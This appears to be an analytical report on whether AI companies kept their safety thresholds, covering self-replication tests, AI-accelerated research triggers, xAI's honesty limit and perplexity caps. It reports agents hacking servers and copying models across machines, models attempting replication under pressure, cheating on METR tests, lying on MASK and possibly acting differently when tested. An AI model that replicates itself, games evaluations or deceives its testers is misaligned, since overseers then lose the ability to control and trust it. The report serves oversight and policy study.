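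The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these groups of tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them.

The Institute thought that models were still unlikely to succeed in the real world. Its tasks are simplified, and testers score them separately, whereas a model replicating in the real world would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. If a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each of the four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time.

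RepliBench also gives some idea of whether a later model would have reached Anthropic's old trigger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups when it had ten tries at each task. A 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries corresponds to a success rate of about 7% per try. That is a little under the 10% that Anthropic had required for Claude 3, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet exceeded it on three-quarters of the groups, while Anthropic had required only half. The tasks are different, so this doesn't show that the model would have reached the boundary, but it suggests that Anthropic dropped the trigger only months before a model might have come close to it.

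None of this shows that models will replicate without being told to. The Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts. Air and colleagues cite other work in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure while managing a cluster of computers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds a test in which an automated process keeps shutting down the services that an agent is running. Spontaneous replication isn't required to meet the trigger, however, because OpenAI's definition also covers a model that replicates on instruction.

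### Breaking in first

By May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade had combined hacking and copying in one test. They gave an agent a single prompt and the name of a target server. The agent had to find a weakness in a web application, break into the machine behind it, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer questions. They tested Claude and GPT models from three releases each.

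| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 12 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights and were copying a Qwen model instead, so strictly speaking they did not replicate themselves. The percentages also exclude refusals. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and counting those would lower its score to 15%.

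The Claude models rarely failed to break in. Opus 4.5 got full control of the target in all 37 runs, but usually failed to get the copied model working. Opus 4.6, released three months later, mostly solved that problem. Copying a model onto new hardware was one of the two weak stages in the British results, so this is real progress, at least against easy targets.

The Qwen models did copy themselves. One with 27 billion parameters succeeded in a third of the runs it didn't refuse. In a separate demonstration, the researchers started it once in Canada, and it spread in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy broke into the next machine without human help. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the researchers ended the experiment.

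Air and colleagues had rented and prepared all of those machines. Each target had one simple weakness and none of the defenses a real company would use, and the web application held login details for the machine behind it, which is rare in practice. The agent also had the targets' locations. The researchers think the main remaining bottleneck is finding servers on the open internet that have suitable processors and that current models can break into. They didn't test this, or whether a copy could survive attempts to remove it from a machine.

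They expect these obstacles to shrink as capable models get smaller and suitable servers become more common. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. But that median is for intrusions by people trying to hide, and an agent that transfers over a hundred gigabytes and then occupies an expensive processor might be noticed sooner.

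A later, more cautious review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), rated the evidence on autonomous replication "Speculative" because a Fudan study and RepliBench had opposing results. The review covered models only up to mid-2025, so its rating doesn't establish what the 2026 models can do.

They also point out that it may be impossible to run realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities responsibly. Testers need a substitute, as they do with weapons, so a company worried about a model surviving in the wild needs a red line that the model can cross in a laboratory, as Anthropic had in 2023.

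### Was the trigger met?

The answer depends heavily on the definition.

| Definition | Has a model met it? |
|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues: a running, separate copy on a machine the system can already access | Yes, 11 of 32 systems by March 2025 |
| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*: a complete working copy on other machines, without supervision | Yes, Qwen models in 2026, on machines that researchers had prepared |
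| Anthropic, 2023: 50% success on a list of laboratory tasks | Not by October 2024, on Anthropic's account |
| OpenAI, 2023: self-replication with minimal human instruction | Yes if a prepared machine counts, otherwise not shown |
| OpenAI, 2025: survival, replication and crimes causing severe harm, without other tracked abilities | Not shown |

Anthropic rewrote its commitment on self-replication before it had to act on it. When it dropped the trigger, it still classed all of its models as ASL-2. Opus 4, released seven months later, left a working copy in only 2 of Palisade's 36 runs. Opus 4.6 might well have reached a laboratory threshold like the one from 2023, but by then Anthropic had no replication threshold to act on.

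The same conclusion applies to OpenAI, with more doubt. The Fudan systems worked from a short instruction, which is arguably "minimal", and they used weaker models than OpenAI's best. If copying onto a prepared machine was enough, OpenAI may have had a model at the Critical level before April 2025, and it did not act as though it had. But Critical was the highest level on OpenAI's scale, and it would be odd for that level to include moving files between two prepared computers. On a stricter reading, OpenAI's models were far from the trigger when it made the change, since GPT-5 came out four months later and produced no working copies in 47 runs.

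GPT-5.4 produced twelve. Under the April 2025 framework, that result could lead OpenAI to do more research but could not by itself block a release. Altman had asked the Senate to make it possible to block a release on those grounds.

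## AI that does AI research as a trigger

In the same April 2025 revision that removed its threshold for self-replication, OpenAI set two thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. They are among the most elaborate triggers in the industry. OpenAI worries that new abilities and their dangers could arrive faster than people can find and deal with them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also written triggers for AI-accelerated research. By 2026, AI agents were doing enough of the research inside AI companies that the exact wording of these triggers mattered.

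### How three companies define it

A company can tell that AI is taking over its research by looking at the work its models do in place of people, or at how quickly its new models improve on its old ones.

| Company | Work that AI can do | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, against a 2024 baseline | None |
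| OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research agent | A generational improvement in one-fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Fully automates entry-level research | Dramatic acceleration |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replaces all its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Twice the previous rate, plausibly because of automation |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Replaces any Google team working to improve AI, at about the same cost | Substantially faster than in the past |

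OpenAI promised to halt development if a model reached its Critical threshold for self-improvement, but at the High threshold it promised only security controls of a certain standard. It had already promised those controls for any model rated High in biology or cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) records that the company was treating its models as High in both by July 2026. A High rating for self-improvement would therefore have added little to what OpenAI had to do, so it had no strong reason to avoid one.

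Anthropic has changed its threshold repeatedly since adding it in October 2024. The first version covered systems that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025, Anthropic split it into the two thresholds in the table. The February 2026 rewrite replaced both with a single threshold. Anthropic revised how it would judge that threshold in April and again in July. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

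Anthropic's July wording specifies what doubling the rate of progress means, using the example of a year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Progress at twice that rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Progress at five times that rate, the pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold, would bring a gain of about 59,000-fold. If automation tripled the pace of AI progress, it would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

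Anthropic also requires the new pace to be double the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly be a large part of the reason, and the trend must look likely to lead to greater acceleration.

In July, Anthropic decided that its threshold would not be met if AI tools doubled what its researchers could achieve while further improvements became twice as hard to find. Progress would then continue at its old rate, though without AI it would be half as fast. Anthropic's reason was that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is no sign of that. This is a sensible reading of the danger, but it means that AI could become responsible for half of a company's progress without meeting the threshold. If improvements then became easier to find again, progress could accelerate suddenly.

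Anthropic says that if the threshold were met, it would complete ambitious security projects, keep and analyze logs of all critical AI development, and publish reports that an outside expert has reviewed. It would not automatically stop development, and whether it would have to delay a model depends on its competitors.

### One-fifth of the 2024 time

OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3, "sped up to just 4 weeks". If four weeks is one-fifth of the original time, the step originally took about 20 weeks. That is close to the 19 weeks between the full release of o1 on December 5, 2024, and the release of o3 on April 16, 2025.

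Other dates are just as defensible. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and announced o3 that December, 14 weeks later. To reach Critical, OpenAI would have to make the same step in one-fifth of that time, or under three weeks. If the step is measured to the release of o3 instead, it took 31 weeks, and the limit is about six weeks.

The table applies the 20-week baseline to OpenAI's main releases of 2026. The date for GPT-5.5 comes from Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026), and the others come from OpenAI's system cards.

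| Step | Dates in 2026 | Gap | Speed against 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 | April 23 to July 9 | 11 weeks | 1.8 times |
| GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra | July 9 to September 3 | 8 weeks | 2.5 times |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | September 3 to November 17 | 10.7 weeks | 1.9 times |

If each of these steps was as large as the one from o1 to o3, OpenAI was progressing about twice as fast as in 2024, well short of five times as fast.

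But release dates are a poor measure, because a company can shorten the gaps just by releasing more models. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and Luna to its documentation for Astra on September 22, 19 days after Astra came out. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes them as faster, cheaper models trained with similar methods, so they were hardly a new generation. On October 26, the company published an addendum to the Astra card for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 22 days later it released GPT-6.2. Anyone who counted every release would find two gaps of less than four weeks and might conclude that OpenAI had briefly reached the Critical pace.

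Release dates can also hide progress, because a company may have a much better model it hasn't released. A LessWrong commentary, *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it had been training a new internal model since August 28, six days before Astra's release, with "unprecedented performance in our benchmarks". The commentary treats this model as a generation ahead of Astra after about a week of training. If so, the gap between generations inside OpenAI may be much shorter than the gap between releases. But the research needed to design a training run takes longer than the run itself, so a week-long run doesn't mean that OpenAI can produce a new generation every week.

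OpenAI also did not define how large a generational improvement is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol varies widely by subject. On a test of finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, run by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. On a test of predicting how well altered viruses package their genetic material, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529. OpenAI could fix this by naming one measure in advance. Its leaders have since suggested basing limits on AI on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

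Even with perfect measurements, the one-fifth test would detect the acceleration late, because the pace has to last for "several months". At four weeks per generation, OpenAI would build about three generations in three months before it could be sure that it should have halted. OpenAI acknowledges this by calling the test a lagging indicator and the superhuman research agent a leading one. The halt would therefore come in time only if OpenAI could recognize such an agent, and it has not specified how it would do that.

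### OpenAI's rulings

OpenAI rated its models on AI self-improvement three times in under five months. It rated all the GPT-5.6 models below High in July and GPT-6 Astra below High in September. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

For the July and September rulings, OpenAI used five tests:

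- In the debugging test, a model has to find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days.
- In a second test, it writes efficient low-level code for OpenAI's hardware.
- In a third, it speeds up the training of a small language model on a single processor. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means that it cut the training time by that much and made training about 3.6 times as fast.
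- In a fourth, it has five hours to improve an existing small model on a chosen task.
- In the last, it enters 72 machine-learning competitions, including one on predicting how cells behave.

OpenAI had introduced this set of tests with GPT-5.6 because models were nearing the maximum score on one older test and another contained problems that nobody could have solved under the test conditions. These were good reasons to change the tests, but the change made it harder to track how close the company's models were to a fixed line.

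Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, equivalent to fixing 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI wrote that this was below its "indicative threshold" for High but did not state the threshold beside the result. Astra could have been anywhere from one bug short (80.49%) to nine (100%). The LessWrong commentary fairly criticizes the card for not explaining how much improvement would have called for a reaction. For some biology tests in the same card, OpenAI gives the expert score it uses as a threshold, so readers can see whether Astra is above or below it.

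METR also gave OpenAI limited outside evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected so much cheating in its software tests that it did not consider its main result reliable. It judged from other tests and OpenAI's incident reports that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI defines Critical as fully automated research, so METR's judgment did not show whether the model had reached High.

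These tests measure how well a model does isolated tasks, while High depends on how much it helps OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI has some evidence on that too. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern". This is consistent with its ruling on Astra the same month, because a research intern is a good deal less useful than a strong mid-career engineer.

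On November 18, the day after it released GPT-6.2, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The company estimated that in October, working without help, its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users.

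Agents that finish fewer than half of such tasks can still be useful, because OpenAI can run many at once. Suppose a researcher gives agents ten three-hour tasks a day and spends half an hour checking each result. At a 46% success rate, the agents would do 13.8 hours of useful work for 5 hours of checking, a net gain of 8.8 hours, or about what a full-time assistant would add. At March's 23%, the net gain would have been only 1.9 hours. Doubling the success rate more than quadruples the net gain because checking takes the same amount of time.

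Apart from the success rates, these numbers are invented, but they show how a company could honestly rule one model below High and a slightly better one above it a few months later. They also show what OpenAI would need to publish for anyone to verify the ruling. If checking each task took an hour, the net gain in October would be 3.8 hours, and in March the agents would have taken more time than they saved.

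The median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A company might spend that much on an experienced engineer. OpenAI doesn't pay list price for its own models, and heavy use doesn't prove that the work is good, but the comparison still made a High rating reasonable by November.

It may even have been late. The October figures come from before GPT-6.2's release, though staff may already have been using that model. If they were using Astra instead, which OpenAI had ruled below High, it might have been giving researchers nearly as much help as High requires. The delay would have made little practical difference, because Astra already required High-standard security on other grounds. The verdict on High is "kept" if OpenAI's security met that standard, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

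OpenAI has documented less about the Critical threshold for self-improvement than about High. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on the tests for Critical abilities in biology and cybersecurity. For self-improvement, its section on threshold tests covers High, and the next section covers "additional informational assessments". Now that a model has reached High, OpenAI needs a test for Critical more urgently than another test for High.

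### Anthropic asked its staff

In February 2026, Anthropic relied largely on its employees' judgment to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two 2025 thresholds. The model had done so well on most of the company's automated tests of AI research that the tests were no longer much help in showing it was below the threshold. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the 16 staff members surveyed thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools around it.

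The survey covered only 16 people, and they work for Anthropic, whose model they were judging. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, zero out of 16 would be compatible with about one in six of their colleagues disagreeing. But the question was whether the model could replace a junior colleague, and asking people who work with both is a better way to find out than running a test that most new models pass. The survey would be more convincing if an outside body chose the respondents and collected their answers anonymously.

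Later that month, Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold in its rewrite. The company acknowledges that adding "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" might be sensible, but had not done so as of July. A model that can't replace one junior researcher can't replace the whole research staff, so the survey's answer also rules out the first way of meeting the new threshold.

AI might double the pace of progress while still needing people for some of the work. Asking researchers how productive they feel would not show whether this has happened. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. A researcher who can design twice as many experiments may still have to wait for computers to run them.

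Under the July policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the risk assessment. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that discusses whether its models have crossed the threshold, and at least 200 employees can read the full version. The report must also cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This trigger is much easier to check than the threshold, since Anthropic knows how it uses its models, but it only obliges the company to report on the model.

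### Has AI research sped up enough?

The best outside evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On largely software-related tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. In coding and optimization, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

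These figures are serious evidence that Anthropic's threshold has been met. In March 2025, METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They now double every 3.6 months, nearly twice as fast, and AI has taken over more of the research over the same period. To meet the threshold, automation only has to be a plausible cause of much of the speedup, not a proven one.

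Whether the threshold has been met depends on which earlier period counts as normal. Anthropic's rule calls for comparison with the fastest extended period of progress without much help from AI. METR noted in 2025 that the most recent models were improving faster, with time horizons doubling about every four months. If that period qualifies, the pace has since risen by only about a tenth, and on this evidence the threshold has not been met. Time horizons are also only one measure, mostly of software work, while Anthropic's rule concerns AI capabilities as a whole.

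OpenAI's one-fifth test gives a clearer result. METR had put o1's time horizon at roughly 40 minutes and o3's at roughly an hour and a half, a little more than one doubling. At the November pace, a step of that size would take about 18 weeks, hardly faster than OpenAI's 20-week baseline and far longer than the four weeks the test requires. The release dates suggest a faster pace because new releases came more often, but many of them were smaller steps. A doubling from 13 hours to 27 may be a greater achievement than one from 40 minutes to 80, in which case this calculation understates the recent pace. But OpenAI would have reached Critical only if the calculation understated the pace more than fourfold.

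The other sign of Critical, a superhuman research agent, is harder to rule out because an unreleased model might be much better than anything METR has tested. But OpenAI's agents failed three-quarters of the time at writing code that serves models, and it's hard to see how they could fully automate AI research while people still had to do much of that work. The public evidence therefore supports OpenAI's reading, and the promise to halt over self-improvement is "not yet tested". If the company had a superhuman agent and chose not to recognize it as one, outsiders would have no test result with which to dispute that.

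Google DeepMind has given two accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own progress. In October 2026, it reported that AI was writing most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed the unusually high score of a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

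Both accounts could be true if AI is doing much of the work while progress gets harder for other reasons, leaving the overall rate about the same. Anthropic excluded this case in July, and it would not meet Google DeepMind's pace threshold either, which requires progress to be substantially faster than in the past. Something may also have changed between October and late November, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using "recursive self-improvement" loosely to mean engineers working with good coding tools. The index is internal and Google DeepMind put no number on "substantially", so the verdict on its threshold is "cannot be judged".

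## Thresholds written as numbers

Google DeepMind could have made its promise easier to check by specifying how much faster "substantially faster" is. Once a company publishes a number, outsiders can compare it with a test result instead of guessing what the company's leaders meant. But people then argue about which models the number covers and whether the test was good, and the company gains a reason to game the test.

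### A limit on lying

On August 20, 2025, xAI (2025), the maker of the Grok models, published a framework with an unusually plain threshold. Its "risk acceptance criteria" for deploying a system required "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a test of honesty.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher takes this to mean that xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than half the time. xAI never wrote that it would withhold such a model, though it's hard to see what else an acceptance criterion is for. The framework also allows for exceptions, stating that for a particular "type of release", the benefits might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies.

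In *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), testers first ask a model a factual question in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. Then they ask about the same fact several times in a neutral way, to establish what the model believes. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, reproduces an example in which the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model's answer to the tourist counts as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answers, but not if it dodges the question.

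A model could therefore meet xAI's limit while rarely giving an honest answer. According to the LessWrong post, an older model, Grok 2, lied 63% of the time, was honest only 14% of the time, and was mostly evasive otherwise. The limit was also lenient for its time, since eight of the ten models whose lying rates Ren and colleagues list would have met it.

The table shows the rates that xAI reported for its own models.

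| Model | Date of model card | Dishonesty rate | Below one half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Yes, on a modified test |
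| Grok 4.5 | 2026 | 0.67% | Yes, under different grading |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | Yes, under different grading |

xAI exceeded the limit within a week. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, the company reported the 71.9% and did not mention the threshold. It wrote that the result raised no serious concerns because the model was meant for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant. Earlier in the same card, it had written that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running the tests.

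The LessWrong post's objection is that the framework had no exception for coding models. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a coding agent, because it acts on a computer as well as answering questions. Both objections are fair. xAI might have invoked its exit clause, but that required arguing that the benefits of release outweighed the risk, and xAI argued only that the risk was low. The verdict is "reached and not acted on".

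xAI does deserve some credit for publishing the result. It had skipped three of its usual tests for this model, and if it had skipped MASK too, nobody would have known. The number also did its job, in that outsiders could see at once that xAI had gone past its own limit. Nobody could have shown that with Zuckerberg's "qualitative change".

The coding argument did not apply to Grok 4 Fast, a general-purpose model released in September. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), it lied 47% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it did not. Even if the limit applied to the model as a whole, the average of the two modes was 55%, which is still too high. xAI found that telling the model to be truthful would cut the rates to 21% and 54%, so the non-reasoning mode would still have failed. The company also wrote that its deployed instructions did not include this one,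 although it had written in its framework a month earlier that it directly instructs its models not to deceive. This is a second case of "reached and not acted on".

### Is 49% less than half?

Grok 4.1 Thinking passed with a score of 49%. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a test of 1,000 questions, so the model lied on about 490 of them. The standard error, roughly how much the score would vary with a different 1,000 questions of the same kind, is √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. A model with a true lying rate of 50% would score 49% or lower on more than a quarter of such tests.

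xAI had promised only a score below one half on this test, so it kept its promise. But the score doesn't establish that the model lies less than half the time under this sort of pressure. For 95% confidence in that, xAI would have needed a score of about 47% or lower. To put two standard errors between 49% and 50%, it would have needed some 10,000 questions.

The grading adds more doubt. A language model judges the answers, and Ren and colleagues agreed with it on 86.4% of the 150 examples they checked by hand. At that rate, human graders would disagree with about 136 of the 1,000 verdicts. If the model had missed 73 lies and wrongly counted 63 other answers as lies, the correct total would be 500, and Grok 4.1 would have failed.

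The model also passed despite lying more often than Grok 4. The rate rose from 43% to 49%, an increase probably too large to be due to chance. Because the limit was pass-or-fail, it did not require xAI to respond to the increase.

xAI's framework had one other numerical limit, which required its systems to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The company didn't specify whether this included questions from people trying to get around the safeguards. For Grok 4.1, the filter that is supposed to catch such questions missed 3% of those about biology. When testers added a prompt injection, text designed to override the safeguards, it missed 20%. The model may have refused some of the questions that got through, so this doesn't prove a breach. But xAI could have been comfortably within its limit or well outside it, depending on a choice it had left open.

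### A new test, then no number

In December 2025, xAI (2025) repeated the MASK limit and the exit clause in a new framework written to comply with California's Senate Bill 53, which gave the limit some legal weight.

For the next model, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 27% on a "modified version" of MASK. The card compares this with Grok 4's earlier 43%, but xAI did not explain the modification or say whether it had tested Grok 4 again, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

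In June 2026, xAI (2026) removed the MASK limit and did not replace it with another number. It now promises to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". This approach lets a company weigh evidence that a single score would miss. But outsiders would find it very hard to show that xAI had broken the new promise, which makes the promise safer for xAI under a law that punishes companies for breaking their promises.

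xAI still publishes an honesty score. In xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, it gives a rate of 0.67% and describes this as a release indicator "rather than a pass/fail result". The rate is so low partly because xAI no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. That is a sensible correction, and readers of the LessWrong post had complained about exactly this problem with the zoo question. It also means that one half would be an absurdly high limit for the new test. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 1.90%, nearly three times the rate for Grok 4.5, and there is no longer any published line to compare it with.

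The LessWrong post's deeper objection is that MASK mostly measures whether a model will lie when someone wants it to, while the worry about losing control is that a model might deceive people to pursue its own goals. Such a model could behave honestly whenever it suspected a test, so even a perfect score would have been weak evidence of safety. xAI acknowledged in its framework that models may act differently if they recognize a test, but it still relied on MASK.

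### A hundred billion dollars' worth of AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft had a better reason to agree on a number, because a lot of money depended on it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) begins in 2019, when OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology.

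OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Two companies with opposite interests could argue about that definition for years. OpenAI and Microsoft instead used a sum of money in a 2023 agreement, which The Information reported on and Willison quotes. OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

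The definition concerned the *ability* to generate profits, which is harder to check than profits already made. OpenAI might have declared AGI based on a forecast that Microsoft disputed. Profit is also a poor measure of what an AI system can do. If OpenAI sold a modest assistant to 500 million people and made a profit of $20 a year from each, it would make $100 billion in ten years, even if the assistant didn't outperform anyone at most kinds of work. A far more capable system might never make that much if competitors drove its price down to cost.

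In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until the panel did so. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or after 2030, whichever came first. Safety frameworks generally leave such decisions to people inside the company. Microsoft had a lot to lose from a false declaration and enough leverage to insist on outside judges, but nobody has comparable leverage when a company writes its own safety framework.

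Microsoft and OpenAI said in February 2026 that the AGI definition and process in their contract were unchanged. In April they rewrote the deal. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive license through 2032, and OpenAI pays it a capped share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reach the same conclusion. The verdict on the clause is "rewritten before it fell due".

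When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, could therefore announce AGI without any apparent effect on the contract. He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached it, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. His opinion would have mattered more to Microsoft under the October 2025 terms, but it still would not have been enough, because OpenAI would have had to make a declaration and the panel would have had to agree.

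### Perplexity

The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that Altman and Brockman had proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

A limit could require labs to show that they have adequate safeguards before they build a language model with a perplexity below a certain value. A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and testers calculate perplexity from the probabilities it gave to the words that did. If these were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for three words, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave each correct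 word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

This would avoid some of the problems with MASK. Testers can use millions of words instead of a thousand questions, which makes the sampling error very small, and they don't need a judge to decide what counts as a lie.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, responded in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), where he gave its own figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable, and that relying on it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns a reward for succeeding. Much of a modern model's skill comes from this training. A model can learn to repair software this way without getting better at guessing the next word of a newspaper article. Better tools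 and more time to think can also make it more useful without changing its perplexity.

A lab that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning without changing the number. The limit might then make models harder to trust, because models rewarded for passing tests sometimes learn to cheat on them.

A lab near the limit could easily game the measure by making its model look worse at prediction. Suppose the better model's first choice was correct all three times. The lab could add a final step that halves the probability of the first choice and spreads the other half thinly over thousands of other words. Each correct word would then get a probability of 1/4, and the perplexity would go back up to 4. The model's first choices would not change, so it could still give the same answers.

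The lab could also change how the model divides text. If the first model had read the same passage as two long chunks instead of three words, the total probability of 1/64 would give a perplexity of 8 instead of 4. Testers can prevent this by measuring per character, and they can catch the extra step if the lab lets them examine the model. Labs would have to agree on these rules, and on a secret set of texts, for a limit to mean the same thing for all of them.

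A perplexity limit might still work alongside a second limit on the length of the tasks a model can complete, which would capture progress from reinforcement learning. But someone would have to choose the tasks and grade the results, and labs would have the same reasons as xAI to argue that a particular model or task shouldn't count.

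## When a threshold called for safeguards

Companies have a better record with thresholds that require them to add safeguards than with thresholds that require them to stop. A company that adds filters and tighter security can still sell the model, so it has less reason to argue that the threshold doesn't apply. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards before they knew whether a model needed them. The main dispute is about one safeguard that OpenAI left out.

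### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic reasoned that such a model would greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage, and saw no clear reason to expect defenses to improve as much.

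The policy required Anthropic to apply its ASL-3 safeguards if a model reached the threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established whether the model needed ASL-3, but its evaluators thought the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. The company therefore applied ASL-3 for the first time. It still decided model by model, and released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older ASL-2 safeguards.

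Anthropic could do this without a long delay because it had started early. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but the company began building the safeguards because it expected that a model would need them soon. If it had waited for a worrying result from Opus 4, it would have had to hold the model back while it built them, because its policy allowed a release only if the model was well below the thresholds or the safeguards were ready.

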